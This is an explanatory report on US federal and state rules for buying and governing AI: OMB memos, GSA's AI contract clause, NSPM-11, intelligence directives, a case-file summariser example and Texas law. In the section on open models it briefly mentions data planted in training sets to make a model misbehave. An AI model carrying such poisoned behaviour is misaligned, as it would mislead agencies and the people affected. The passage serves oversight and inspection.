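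Agencies can save more time by sharing assessments. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results. In *AI in action* (2025), GSA said it expected to complete the first three "Low" authorisations under a faster route for AI in January 2026. Its USAi platform lets agencies compare models from different suppliers without an up-front cost. OPM keeps shared templates for impact assessments, and the Department of Labor checks each request against tools it already has.

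Shared work covers only what systems have in common. A "Low" authorisation is for services where a breach would do limited harm, so it would probably be too weak for 100,000 people's medical records. A comparison on USAi also does not replace the agency's own test on disability files.

Sorting AI systems by risk saves assessment time. HHS reported 271 AI uses in fiscal year 2024 and expected the number to nearly double the next year, to perhaps 540. If a full assessment took 80 hours, assessing all 540 would take 43,200 hours. If a tenth were high-impact and got the full assessment, while the rest got a four-hour check, the total would fall to about 6,300 hours. The assessment times and the one-tenth share are assumptions, but the saving would be large under most plausible figures.

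The savings depend on sorting systems by how much scrutiny they need. The third tier in GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) is a poor guide to this by itself. It covers AI features built into existing platforms, including both face matching for Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and software that routes help-desk tickets. GSA applies additional testing and human review to the face matching because it is high-impact.

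The approval rules in GSA's November 2025 directive were more proportionate. The Safety Team could decide alone on research projects and pre-approved applications. Production systems also needed the Chief AI Officer's approval, and high-impact uses went to the governance board. A tool that tidies meeting notes could get a quick decision, leaving the board more time to examine the summariser's error rate.

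## How do agencies write the requirements into contracts?

An agency that buys the case-file summariser needs the supplier's help to carry out its specification. It can't log the passages the search software found unless the supplier hands them over, and it won't know to test a new model version unless someone tells it the model has changed. M-25-21 binds agencies but not their suppliers, so a supplier has to help with testing and records only if its contract requires it.

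The best time for an agency to request a requirement is before it signs the contract, while several companies may still be competing for it. Once an office depends on the system's drafts, the supplier can refuse a new request or charge heavily for it.

### The Profile's contract actions

NIST suggests four actions that relate directly to contracts. GV-6.1-009 applies first because it covers checks on a vendor before purchase. These checks address intellectual property, privacy and security, and NIST suggests looking the vendor up in databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. The checks should also cover products with embedded generative AI, which a buyer might not think of as AI.

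In GV-6.1-004, NIST suggests contracts and service level agreements that specify quality standards, security requirements, and who owns and may use the content. A service level agreement is a supplier's promise about performance, which for software usually means availability. A summariser that is available 99.9% of the time, and so down for about nine hours a year, could still misreport one file in 20. The agency therefore has to define quality in terms of the drafts the summariser produces.

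GV-6.1-006 calls for contract clauses that let the buyer evaluate a third party's "processes and standards". Read narrowly, such clauses give the agency a right to see how the supplier tests its model, but the agency also needs the right to run its own files through the product.

GV-6.2-007 covers liability, unauthorised data collection and notice of serious incidents, but it does not define a serious incident. The contract should define the term, because a supplier might apply it only to data breaches, while an official would also apply it to an invented medical finding.

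### OMB's purchasing memo

OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era purchasing memo but kept much of its substance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that agencies should refine their existing work rather than throw it out.

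M-25-22 tells agencies to obtain four kinds of protection:

- **Monitoring:** terms that let the agency evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, and notice before the vendor adds new AI features.
- **Data:** a ban on using non-public government inputs and outputs to train commercial or public models without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Lock-in:** terms on moving data and models elsewhere, passing on knowledge, and clear licences and prices.
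- **High-impact uses:** terms that let the agency carry out the minimum practices, with early warning to bidders that the use is likely to be high-impact.

The warning to bidders can affect the price. If a company learns only after winning the order that the agency wants test access and documents for an impact assessment, it will probably charge extra for both.

Lock-in is also a safety problem. If the summariser's error rate rises and a rival product does better, an agency that can't export its logs, prompts and test results in a usable format may need a year to change supplier. Officials will keep reading the worse drafts in the meantime.

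M-25-22 leaves agencies to write most of the contract language. "Monitoring rights" could let an agency test the live system at any time under one contract, but mean a quarterly report from the vendor under another.

### The unbiased AI principles

Executive Order 14319, signed by President Trump in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

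OMB implemented the order in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, known as M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for four things:

1. its acceptable use policy, which sets out the uses it permits and forbids;
2. model, system or data cards, which summarise training, test results and known limits;
3. resources for users, such as guides and tutorials;
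4. a way for users to report output that breaks the principles.

An agency that needs more detail can ask how the vendor trained the model and tested it for bias, what controls customers have, and whether another company modified the model. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output.

Large developers already publish most of the basic documents, so the requirement adds little work for them. But the documents describe a general model and don't cover its performance on disability files. The acceptable use policy may be the most useful document for the summariser's buyer, because a vendor may forbid or restrict using its model in decisions about benefits.

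Truth-seeking overlaps with NIST's "valid and reliable", but ideological neutrality has no close equivalent in the AI RMF. Harmful bias in the framework includes a system working worse for some groups than for others. An agency can still test whether the summariser makes more errors on translated records, because that test measures accuracy.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other agencies can buy through, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with terms already agreed. GSA can set AI terms for much of the government by adding one clause to those contracts. An agency that buys through its own contract does not automatically get the clause, but OMB's memos still apply to that agency.

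GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the timing to the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic. The draft would bar a system from refusing to produce output on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies.

After suppliers objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August.

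On 28 September GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a standing departure from procurement regulations that needs no formal rulemaking. It updated memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which was first issued in January for other changes to GSA's rules. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA can rescind the deviation, and it plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments.

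| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government is buying |
| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Still refers to the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
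| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### Which purchases the clause covers

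According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. This covers the summariser, chatbots, agents, and document and productivity tools with a language model in them. The June draft had exempted some AI embedded in common commercial products, as the law firm PilieroMazza explained.

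GSA also narrowed the clause to language models. The March draft covered a statistical model that scores claims for fraud, but the final clause does not. M-25-22 still covers such a model, so the agency has to write the contract terms itself.

The clause also exempts AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, a consultancy hired to evaluate a disability programme might use its chatbot to draft most of the report. The agency receives the report but never uses the chatbot, so the clause would normally not apply, even if the agency relies on the report to decide the programme's future.

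The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, had proposed a different boundary. It would have exempted "incidental" and "supporting" uses of AI but not "core" ones, in which AI directly produces what the contractor delivers. The consultancy's report would have counted as core. GSA's boundary is easier to apply, because an agency can tell whether it has received software but can't easily tell how much of a report AI wrote. To cover such reports, the agency can require consultants to disclose their use of AI and check every source the report cites.

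### Accuracy and uncertainty

The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the unbiased AI principles. One of these principles was that a system "must be truthful". The final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

Both versions require effort rather than a particular result, so neither is easy to enforce. A supplier could test its model sensibly, fix the faults it found and still deliver a summariser that makes material errors in 6% of drafts. The agency would have good evidence of the errors but very little about the supplier's efforts. To have a remedy for a high error rate, the agency must specify a maximum rate in the order.

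Under the final clause, the contractor also "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The March draft applied those words to the AI system. Lawyers could disagree about whether "reasonable efforts" qualifies this duty too. The sensible reading is still that the model's output should state the uncertainty. If one doctor reports that a claimant can stand for two hours and another reports six, the model's draft should give both figures. The clause goes further than the Profile here, because the Profile's actions include no such check.

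### The dispute over ideology

Several commenters on the June draft objected to the unbiased AI principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil society groups called the principles a key concern.

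GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes. She said they reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles, and the government may assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows what that phrase means. Anex-Ries thinks an administration could still use the wording on accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor, though it would have less room to do so than under the drafts.

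A vague standard also creates a problem for honest suppliers. A company can run 300 files through the summariser and count the invented findings. It can't run a comparable test for "ideological" content until the government defines the term, and an official could apply it to accurate but unwelcome output. This risk is probably small for the summariser, but it would be larger for a model that analyses the effects of immigration or climate policy, where political disagreement often extends to the facts.

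### Testing and suspending the live system

The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the tests can cover the system as deployed and configured for its users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the testing tools. A supplier therefore can't insist that the agency test only a demonstration version.

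This may be the most useful term in the clause for an agency with an analytical system, because it provides much of the access that pre-deployment testing and monitoring require. The agency can run the summariser's test files automatically and have officials grade the drafts afterwards. But the clause allows the agency to test without requiring it to, so the term helps find errors only if the agency uses it.

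The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. Both GSA drafts had tied suspension to performance problems, so a supplier could have argued that there was no problem or that it had already been fixed. An agency no longer has to win that argument before it stops using the model. The order should still state whether the agency pays during a suspension, since a manager who has to keep paying for an idle system may hesitate to suspend it.

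### Notice of changes

A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails, or degrades the model's performance or truthfulness. Zava points out that the period begins when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice does not give the agency advance warning.

The difference is large at the summariser's volume of about 274 files a day. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. If the supplier notices at once and reports it a week later, the agency will have about 38 more wrong drafts than usual. If the supplier takes 60 days to notice and then a week to report, the agency will have about 370 more. The agency's own monthly sample might reveal the problem sooner.

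When a replacement is planned, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 calendar days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. Fifteen calendar days include about 11 working days. If grading one draft takes an hour, a test of 300 drafts would occupy four people for most of that time. If officials also had to prepare the correct answers, which would take 1,200 hours, the agency would need about 17 people. The agency should therefore keep a set of test files with correct answers ready.

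A contractor that rents its model from another company has weaker duties. It must pass on notice of a withdrawal within five business days of receiving it, and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency that heard five business days after the developers would have had 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison if it started promptly. A shorter notice from the developer could leave no time for a comparison, and the contractor could not prevent this.

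### Records and government data

For agentic systems, paragraph (f) of the clause requires the contractor to provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved, which model handled the request and who had access. Zava quotes the clause's caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

But the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a supplier that doesn't save the retrieved passages has none to summarise. In March, GSA had proposed a stricter rule that required links to every source and the relevant excerpts. The final clause lets a contractor without a required capability develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava advises pulling one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing.

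The clause covers the data that agencies put into a model and the output they get back. It also covers "government usage context", defined as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, if an office suddenly sends the model 500 files from one clinic, an outsider could infer a fraud inquiry without reading the files. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

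At the end of a contract, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it built from that data, including fine-tuned models, search indexes, backups and copies, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' medical details but could destroy the only evidence of how a disputed finding came about. The agency therefore has to export the logs and check that the copy is complete before the supplier deletes them.

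### Subcontractors and open models

The company that wins an order often combines other companies' products. The summariser's supplier, for example, might rent a model from its developer and computing power from another company. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that under the June draft, the clause's duties applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including some with no part in the main contract.

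Industry disagreed about who should bear the duties. BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models. Nvidia, which releases models that others run, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents contractors, called it unworkable to pass duties down to developers of open-weight models, who may never have heard of the contract.

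GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that process, transmit or otherwise handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors. It must also report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

GSA distinguishes "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data, from "open-weight" models, which come with their weights but without the training data and code. Contractors need not pass on the requirements about foreign origin and control for fully open models, but they must for open-weight models.

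The distinction exists because an inspector can search published training data for material that someone planted to make a model misbehave, but can't do so with weights alone. A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, though, doesn't have to send claimants' data to the developer. Few popular models are fully open, so the exception will help fewer suppliers than its name suggests.

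### The cap on decommissioning costs

Executive Order 14319 requires contracts to make the vendor pay the cost of decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor did not fix. GSA's March draft set no limit on this cost. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added a cap and required written notice and a chance to fix the breach. The final cap is 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

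Suppose the order for the summariser is worth $2 million, and removing the summariser and transferring the records costs $800,000. The supplier would pay at most $500,000, leaving the agency to pay at least $300,000. A supplier can price a known maximum into its bid, whereas unlimited liability might leave only the largest companies willing to compete.

Losing the system's drafts is likely to be a bigger worry for the agency than the cap. If officials have to read files without drafts, the office loses 12,500 hours of saved time a month, and that loss may not count as a decommissioning cost. A rehearsed plan for working without the system would protect the agency better than a higher cap.

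### How the clause compares with the AI RMF

The March draft would have required suppliers to provide, on request, system documentation consistent with NIST's AI RMF and any information the agency needed for its impact assessment under M-25-21. An agency can write both requirements into its own order. The table matches the final clause with the framework by subject.

| Term in the final clause | Closest AI RMF subcategory | What the agency has to add |
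|---|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts towards accuracy | Measure 2.5, on validity and reliability | A maximum error rate and a definition of a material error |
| Automated assessments of the live system | Measure 2.3, on performance in conditions like those of deployment | Test files, graders and a schedule |
| Summary of recorded actions and sources | Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability | A list of what the system must record, and for how long |
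| Suspension at any time | Manage 2.4, on switching off a system | A named manager and a plan for working without it |
| Notice of changes and access to successors | Manage 4.1, on monitoring and managing change | A right to keep the old version until the new one passes |
| Duties for subcontractors | Govern 6.1, on risks from third parties | Its own checks on the companies that handle claimants' data |
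| Deletion of government data | Govern 1.7, on retiring systems safely | An export of the logs first |

The clause contains no procedure for human review (Map 3.5) or for appeals by the people affected (Measure 3.3). A supplier can't make an official review the system's output or give a claimant a hearing, so both remain the agency's work. But a supplier could report error rates for different groups of claimants (Measure 2.11). The clause lets the government test for bias but doesn't require the supplier to report these rates.

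### Three requirements for buying the case-file summariser

An agency could add these terms to the order itself. The wording is a sample that a contracting officer and a lawyer would need to fit to the contract.

On accuracy:

> Before acceptance, the agency will run 300 randomly chosen claim files through the system as officials will use it. The system passes if no more than three drafts contain a material error, meaning a false statement or omission that could change the decision. The contractor may correct the system and have it retested once with new files. If the system fails again, the agency may cancel the order without charge.

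This replaces an argument about effort with a count of errors, but the test is hard to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1% would fail about 35% of the time, and would fail both the first test and a retest about 12% of the time. Bidders will raise their prices to cover that risk. Testing 1,000 files and allowing 19 errors would be just as strict towards a system with a 3% error rate, but would fail a 1% system less than once in 100 tests. Preparing the answers would take 4,000 hours instead of 1,200, so the agency has to choose between using more of its officials' time and paying a higher price.

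On records:

> For every draft, the contractor must give the agency the source pages, extracted text, prompt, retrieved passages, model version and original draft, in an open format, within one day. The contractor must not delete these records until the agency confirms in writing that it holds a complete copy.

The first sentence removes the clause's exception for functions that a system doesn't record. The second preserves the evidence for an appeal despite the duty to delete data. The agency's own software can add the official's edits and approval.

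On changes:

> The contractor must give 30 days' notice before changing the model, search software or scanning software, and must run the old and new versions side by side during that time. The agency may keep the old version until the new one passes the accuracy test. If the old version becomes unavailable first, the contractor must withhold all drafts until the new one passes. The contractor may install an urgent security fix at once if it tells the agency the same day.

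This requirement covers the search and scanning software because either can cause a good model to produce a wrong draft. A supplier that rents its model can't promise that the developer will keep the old version running, so the third sentence requires only what the supplier controls. This gives the agency certainty, but service could be interrupted, and officials would then have to read the files themselves.

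## What rules apply in intelligence, defence and state government?

OMB's seven minimum practices do not apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies or the states, which have their own rules. Some states cite NIST's documents in their laws. The intelligence agencies rarely mention NIST, but their standard for human analysis specifies what a good finding contains more exactly than anything in the AI RMF does.

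### Who is exempt from OMB's practices?

M-25-21 exempts all national security systems, regardless of which agency runs them. It also exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for every system they use. Federal law defines a national security system as one that handles classified information or directly supports intelligence work, military command or weapons. An unclassified benefits system does not normally count, even at the Defense Department. A military office that used the case-file summariser on soldiers' disability claims would therefore have to follow all seven practices. An intelligence agency that used it on its own employees' claims would not, although OMB encourages such agencies to adopt the practices.

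OMB (2024) explained that it exempted national security systems because the laws behind its memorandum gave it no proper basis for including them. It also said that someone still had to manage the risks of these systems.

The exemptions also prevent the public from learning how many AI uses they cover. M-25-21 excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the annual inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

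### The framework of October 2024 and its replacement

For 19 months, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security systems. It accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). Under the framework's terms, OMB's memo covered every other federal use of AI.

The framework banned some uses of AI, two of which concerned analysis. Agencies could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers of this. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to identify whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

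Other uses counted as high-impact and had to meet minimum practices that were similar to OMB's but stricter in places. Agencies had to work against automation bias and were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its remaining risks. A Chief AI Officer who waived a practice had three days to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser, whereas M-25-21 gives the officer 30 days to tell OMB.

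President Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which plainly includes the framework. In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

NSPM-11 bans the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It does not repeat the framework's two bans on analysis, and it sets no minimum practices. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Its definitions of reliability and robustness are close to NIST's, but the four qualities do not include validity or accuracy, so a system that dependably performs the wrong task could satisfy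 all four.

NSPM-11 left the detail to officials, who had until 3 September to issue a policy on AI in national security systems and until 3 October to issue standard testing methods. The policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to publish the policy, and it puts sensitive matters in a classified annex. Until the policy took effect, national security systems had only the rules of individual departments, with no government-wide minimum practices.

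Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens AI governance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as more cautious than the administration's earlier stance. The text supports EPIC on written limits, because general duties have replaced most of the framework's specific bans. Whether practice has loosened depends largely on a policy and an annex that outsiders may never see.

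NSPM-11 is stricter than the civilian rules about changes made by suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. GSA's contract clause requires only that the supplier notify a civilian agency within seven days of identifying a harmful change.

### What the intelligence agencies require of AI

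The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence community's 18 organisations. Its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* guides staff on whether and how to use AI. According to MeriTalk, the six principles include transparency, objectivity and human-centred development, and they supplement the community's code of professional ethics without overriding the law. Like the principles in Executive Order 13960, they set no tests.

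ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, is much firmer. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it in January 2025, three days before leaving office, and ODNI later amended it to reflect President Trump's first orders. Its main rules for analytical systems are these:

- AI must be auditable for performance and for compliance, and each agency must audit it periodically.
- Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate, and they remain responsible for the analysis.
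- Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it.
- Where relevant, AI must enable staff to meet the community's standards for analysis and sourcing.

The AI RMF only implies the first rule, while Directive 505 makes it an explicit duty.

However, the directive relies on two documents that NSPM-11 has rescinded. It requires agencies to carry out impact assessments "consistent with NSM-25" and to base their risk management on the October 2024 framework. The duties to audit, to permit challenge and to label output don't depend on either document, so they could survive, but the duty to assess impacts now refers to instructions that no longer apply. A lawyer could argue that Directive 505 is "associated guidance" and was rescinded with NSM-25, although NSPM-11 is more naturally read as treating it as a policy for ODNI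 to update.

Secrecy makes the audits harder to arrange. If a model might reveal classified data it has handled, its output is classified by default at the highest level of that data. A reviewer without that clearance can't read the output, even when the finding is harmless.

Most of the pressure on agencies is to move quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". He is right, and NIST would agree. But an agency can "course correct" only if it discovers its mistakes, and the audits are meant to find them.

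### The Defense Department's guidance

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is the closest to auditability because it calls for methods, data and documentation that staff can inspect. The department's 2022 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway assigns offices to carry out the principles. M-25-21 cites it as existing guidance for national security systems.

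Directive 3000.09 is more binding but narrower in scope. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software that only recommends targets to a person may not be a weapon system under the directive, even if the person nearly always agrees. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026.

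The department's priorities have also changed. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for faster AI adoption, contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI, and a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Much of the department's guidance on responsible AI is set by policy alone, so officials can change it without Congress.

### Directive 203: a standard for the analysis itself

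Congress required standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. ODNI set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, approved them again in 2015 and 2023. The standards apply to the product that a decision-maker reads, regardless of who helped to write it or what tools they used.

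The current version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for analytic tradecraft, four of which address the faults that make an AI summary misleading.

Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, including age, access to the facts and possible bias. Federal News Network reported that ODNI later extended its citation rules to public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

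An analyst who states how probable something is must use fixed terms. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost no chance" means 1–5%. A confidence level, such as "high confidence", describes the evidence rather than the event, so analysts must not put it in the same sentence as a probability.

Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and name the signs that would favour one of them.

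The summariser's draft might read, "The claimant can stand for six hours in a working day." Written to Directive 203, it would be longer:

> One doctor limited standing to two hours in January 2025 (page 212), and another put the limit at six in May 2026 (page 305). The claimant can probably stand for six hours, assuming the improvement has lasted since May.

The official can now see the conflict in the evidence, the age of each report and the assumption behind the conclusion. "Probably" also has a meaning that the agency can test. Suppose the summariser calls 200 conclusions probable and a careful review confirms 90 of them, or 45%. The Wilson interval runs from about 38% to 52%, below the 55% at which "probably" begins, so the summariser overstates how likely its conclusions are. An agency needs this test because a model may write "probably" without any estimate behind it.

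The table compares the directive with the AI RMF.

| Subject | Directive 203 | Closest part of the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality, age and possible bias of the sources behind a judgement. | Measure 2.8, on transparency, which does not cover individual findings |
| Uncertainty | Use defined terms for probability, and explain the causes of doubt. | Map 2.2, on the limits of the system's knowledge in general |
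| Fact and judgement | Separate information, assumptions and conclusions. | None |
| Alternatives | Assess competing explanations. | None |
| Argument | Put the main message first, and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. | Measure 2.9, on interpreting output in context |
| Consistency | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. | Measure 2.4, which monitors the system and not its conclusions |
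| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, and don't avoid difficult ones. | Measure 2.5, which requires a demonstration |
| Political pressure | Do not shape analysis to suit a policy or an audience. | None |
| Review | Evaluate finished products regularly, and let analysts take complaints to an ombuds. | Measure 3.3, on feedback and appeals |
| Testing before use | None | Measure 2.3, on performance in conditions like those of deployment |
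| Security | None | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience |

The two documents complement each other. Directive 203 describes what a good finding contains, which the AI RMF leaves the agency to decide. The directive does not explain how to measure a machine's error rate, but the AI RMF covers measurement. A benefits office could write the directive's rules on sources, uncertainty and inference into its specification, then use NIST's methods to test whether drafts follow them.

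The directive is written for authors who know which assumptions support their conclusions. A language model can label a sentence an "assumption" without having relied on it, so the labels need checking as much as the facts do. Some of the rules also suit intelligence analysis better than benefits decisions. An analyst should not avoid a hard judgement for fear of error, but a system summarising a benefits file should decline to draft a finding if it can't read 30 of the pages.

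### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI to analyse intelligence, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

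The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether AI proposed the school as a target, repeated an old database entry or had no role in the strike. They also cannot tell what the people who approved the strike saw or how long they had to decide. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each target, because many can work at once and officers may have approved some targets long before the war.

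The reported causes are different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, a system could have analysed it correctly and still identified a school as a target. That would be a fault in sourcing. Directive 203 lists the "age and continued currency of information" among the things an analyst should describe, but it covers intelligence agencies' analytic products, so it may not have applied to a target list that a military command compiled. Over-reliance on AI would mean that people had the means to catch the error and did not use them. Amodei's statement that a human decides doesn't rule this out, since officials can approve a recommendation without examining it.

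The October 2024 framework was still in place on the day of the strike. It banned using AI to identify the presence of civilians without rigorous testing and trained oversight, and that rule was written for decisions of this kind. No public information confirms whether anyone used AI for that purpose at Minab, so the case does not show that the military broke the rule. NSPM-11 removed the rule just over three months later.

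In a classified system, the government holds the records, so only the government can reconstruct a decision. Even Anthropic could not say what its own model had done in such a system. By contrast, a disability claimant can at least appeal and ask for the file.

### Texas: one law for agencies and another with a defence

State agencies make many of the decisions that affect people most, including the first decision on most claims for federal disability benefits. OMB declined to extend its practices to programmes that states run with federal money, so state law matters for systems like the summariser.

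Texas ties its law to NIST more closely than any other state. Senate Bill 1964, in force since September 2025, governs AI in state agencies and local governments. It requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics that aligns with the AI RMF and covers human oversight, accuracy, transparency, privacy, redress and the frequency of evaluation. The department must also set minimum standards, consistent with the AI RMF, for "heightened scrutiny" systems. An agency or supplier that uses such a system must assess its limitations and its risk of unlawful harm.

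A voluntary federal guide has become a benchmark for binding state rules. But heightened scrutiny covers only systems intended to make a consequential decision by themselves or to be a controlling factor in one, and the Act excludes systems that only perform a preparatory task. An agency could argue that the summariser is exempt because it only prepares the file for an official, although it would very probably be high-impact under M-25-21.

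House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies mainly to companies that develop or deploy AI. It prohibits a few uses, such as encouraging self-harm and intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has 60 days to cure a violation and may face a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for one it can't cure.

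A company escapes liability under the Act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The defence also covers violations that the company finds through users' feedback or adversarial testing, even if it does not follow the Profile. Following the Profile is not enough by itself, though summaries often describe the Act as a safe harbour for anyone who does.

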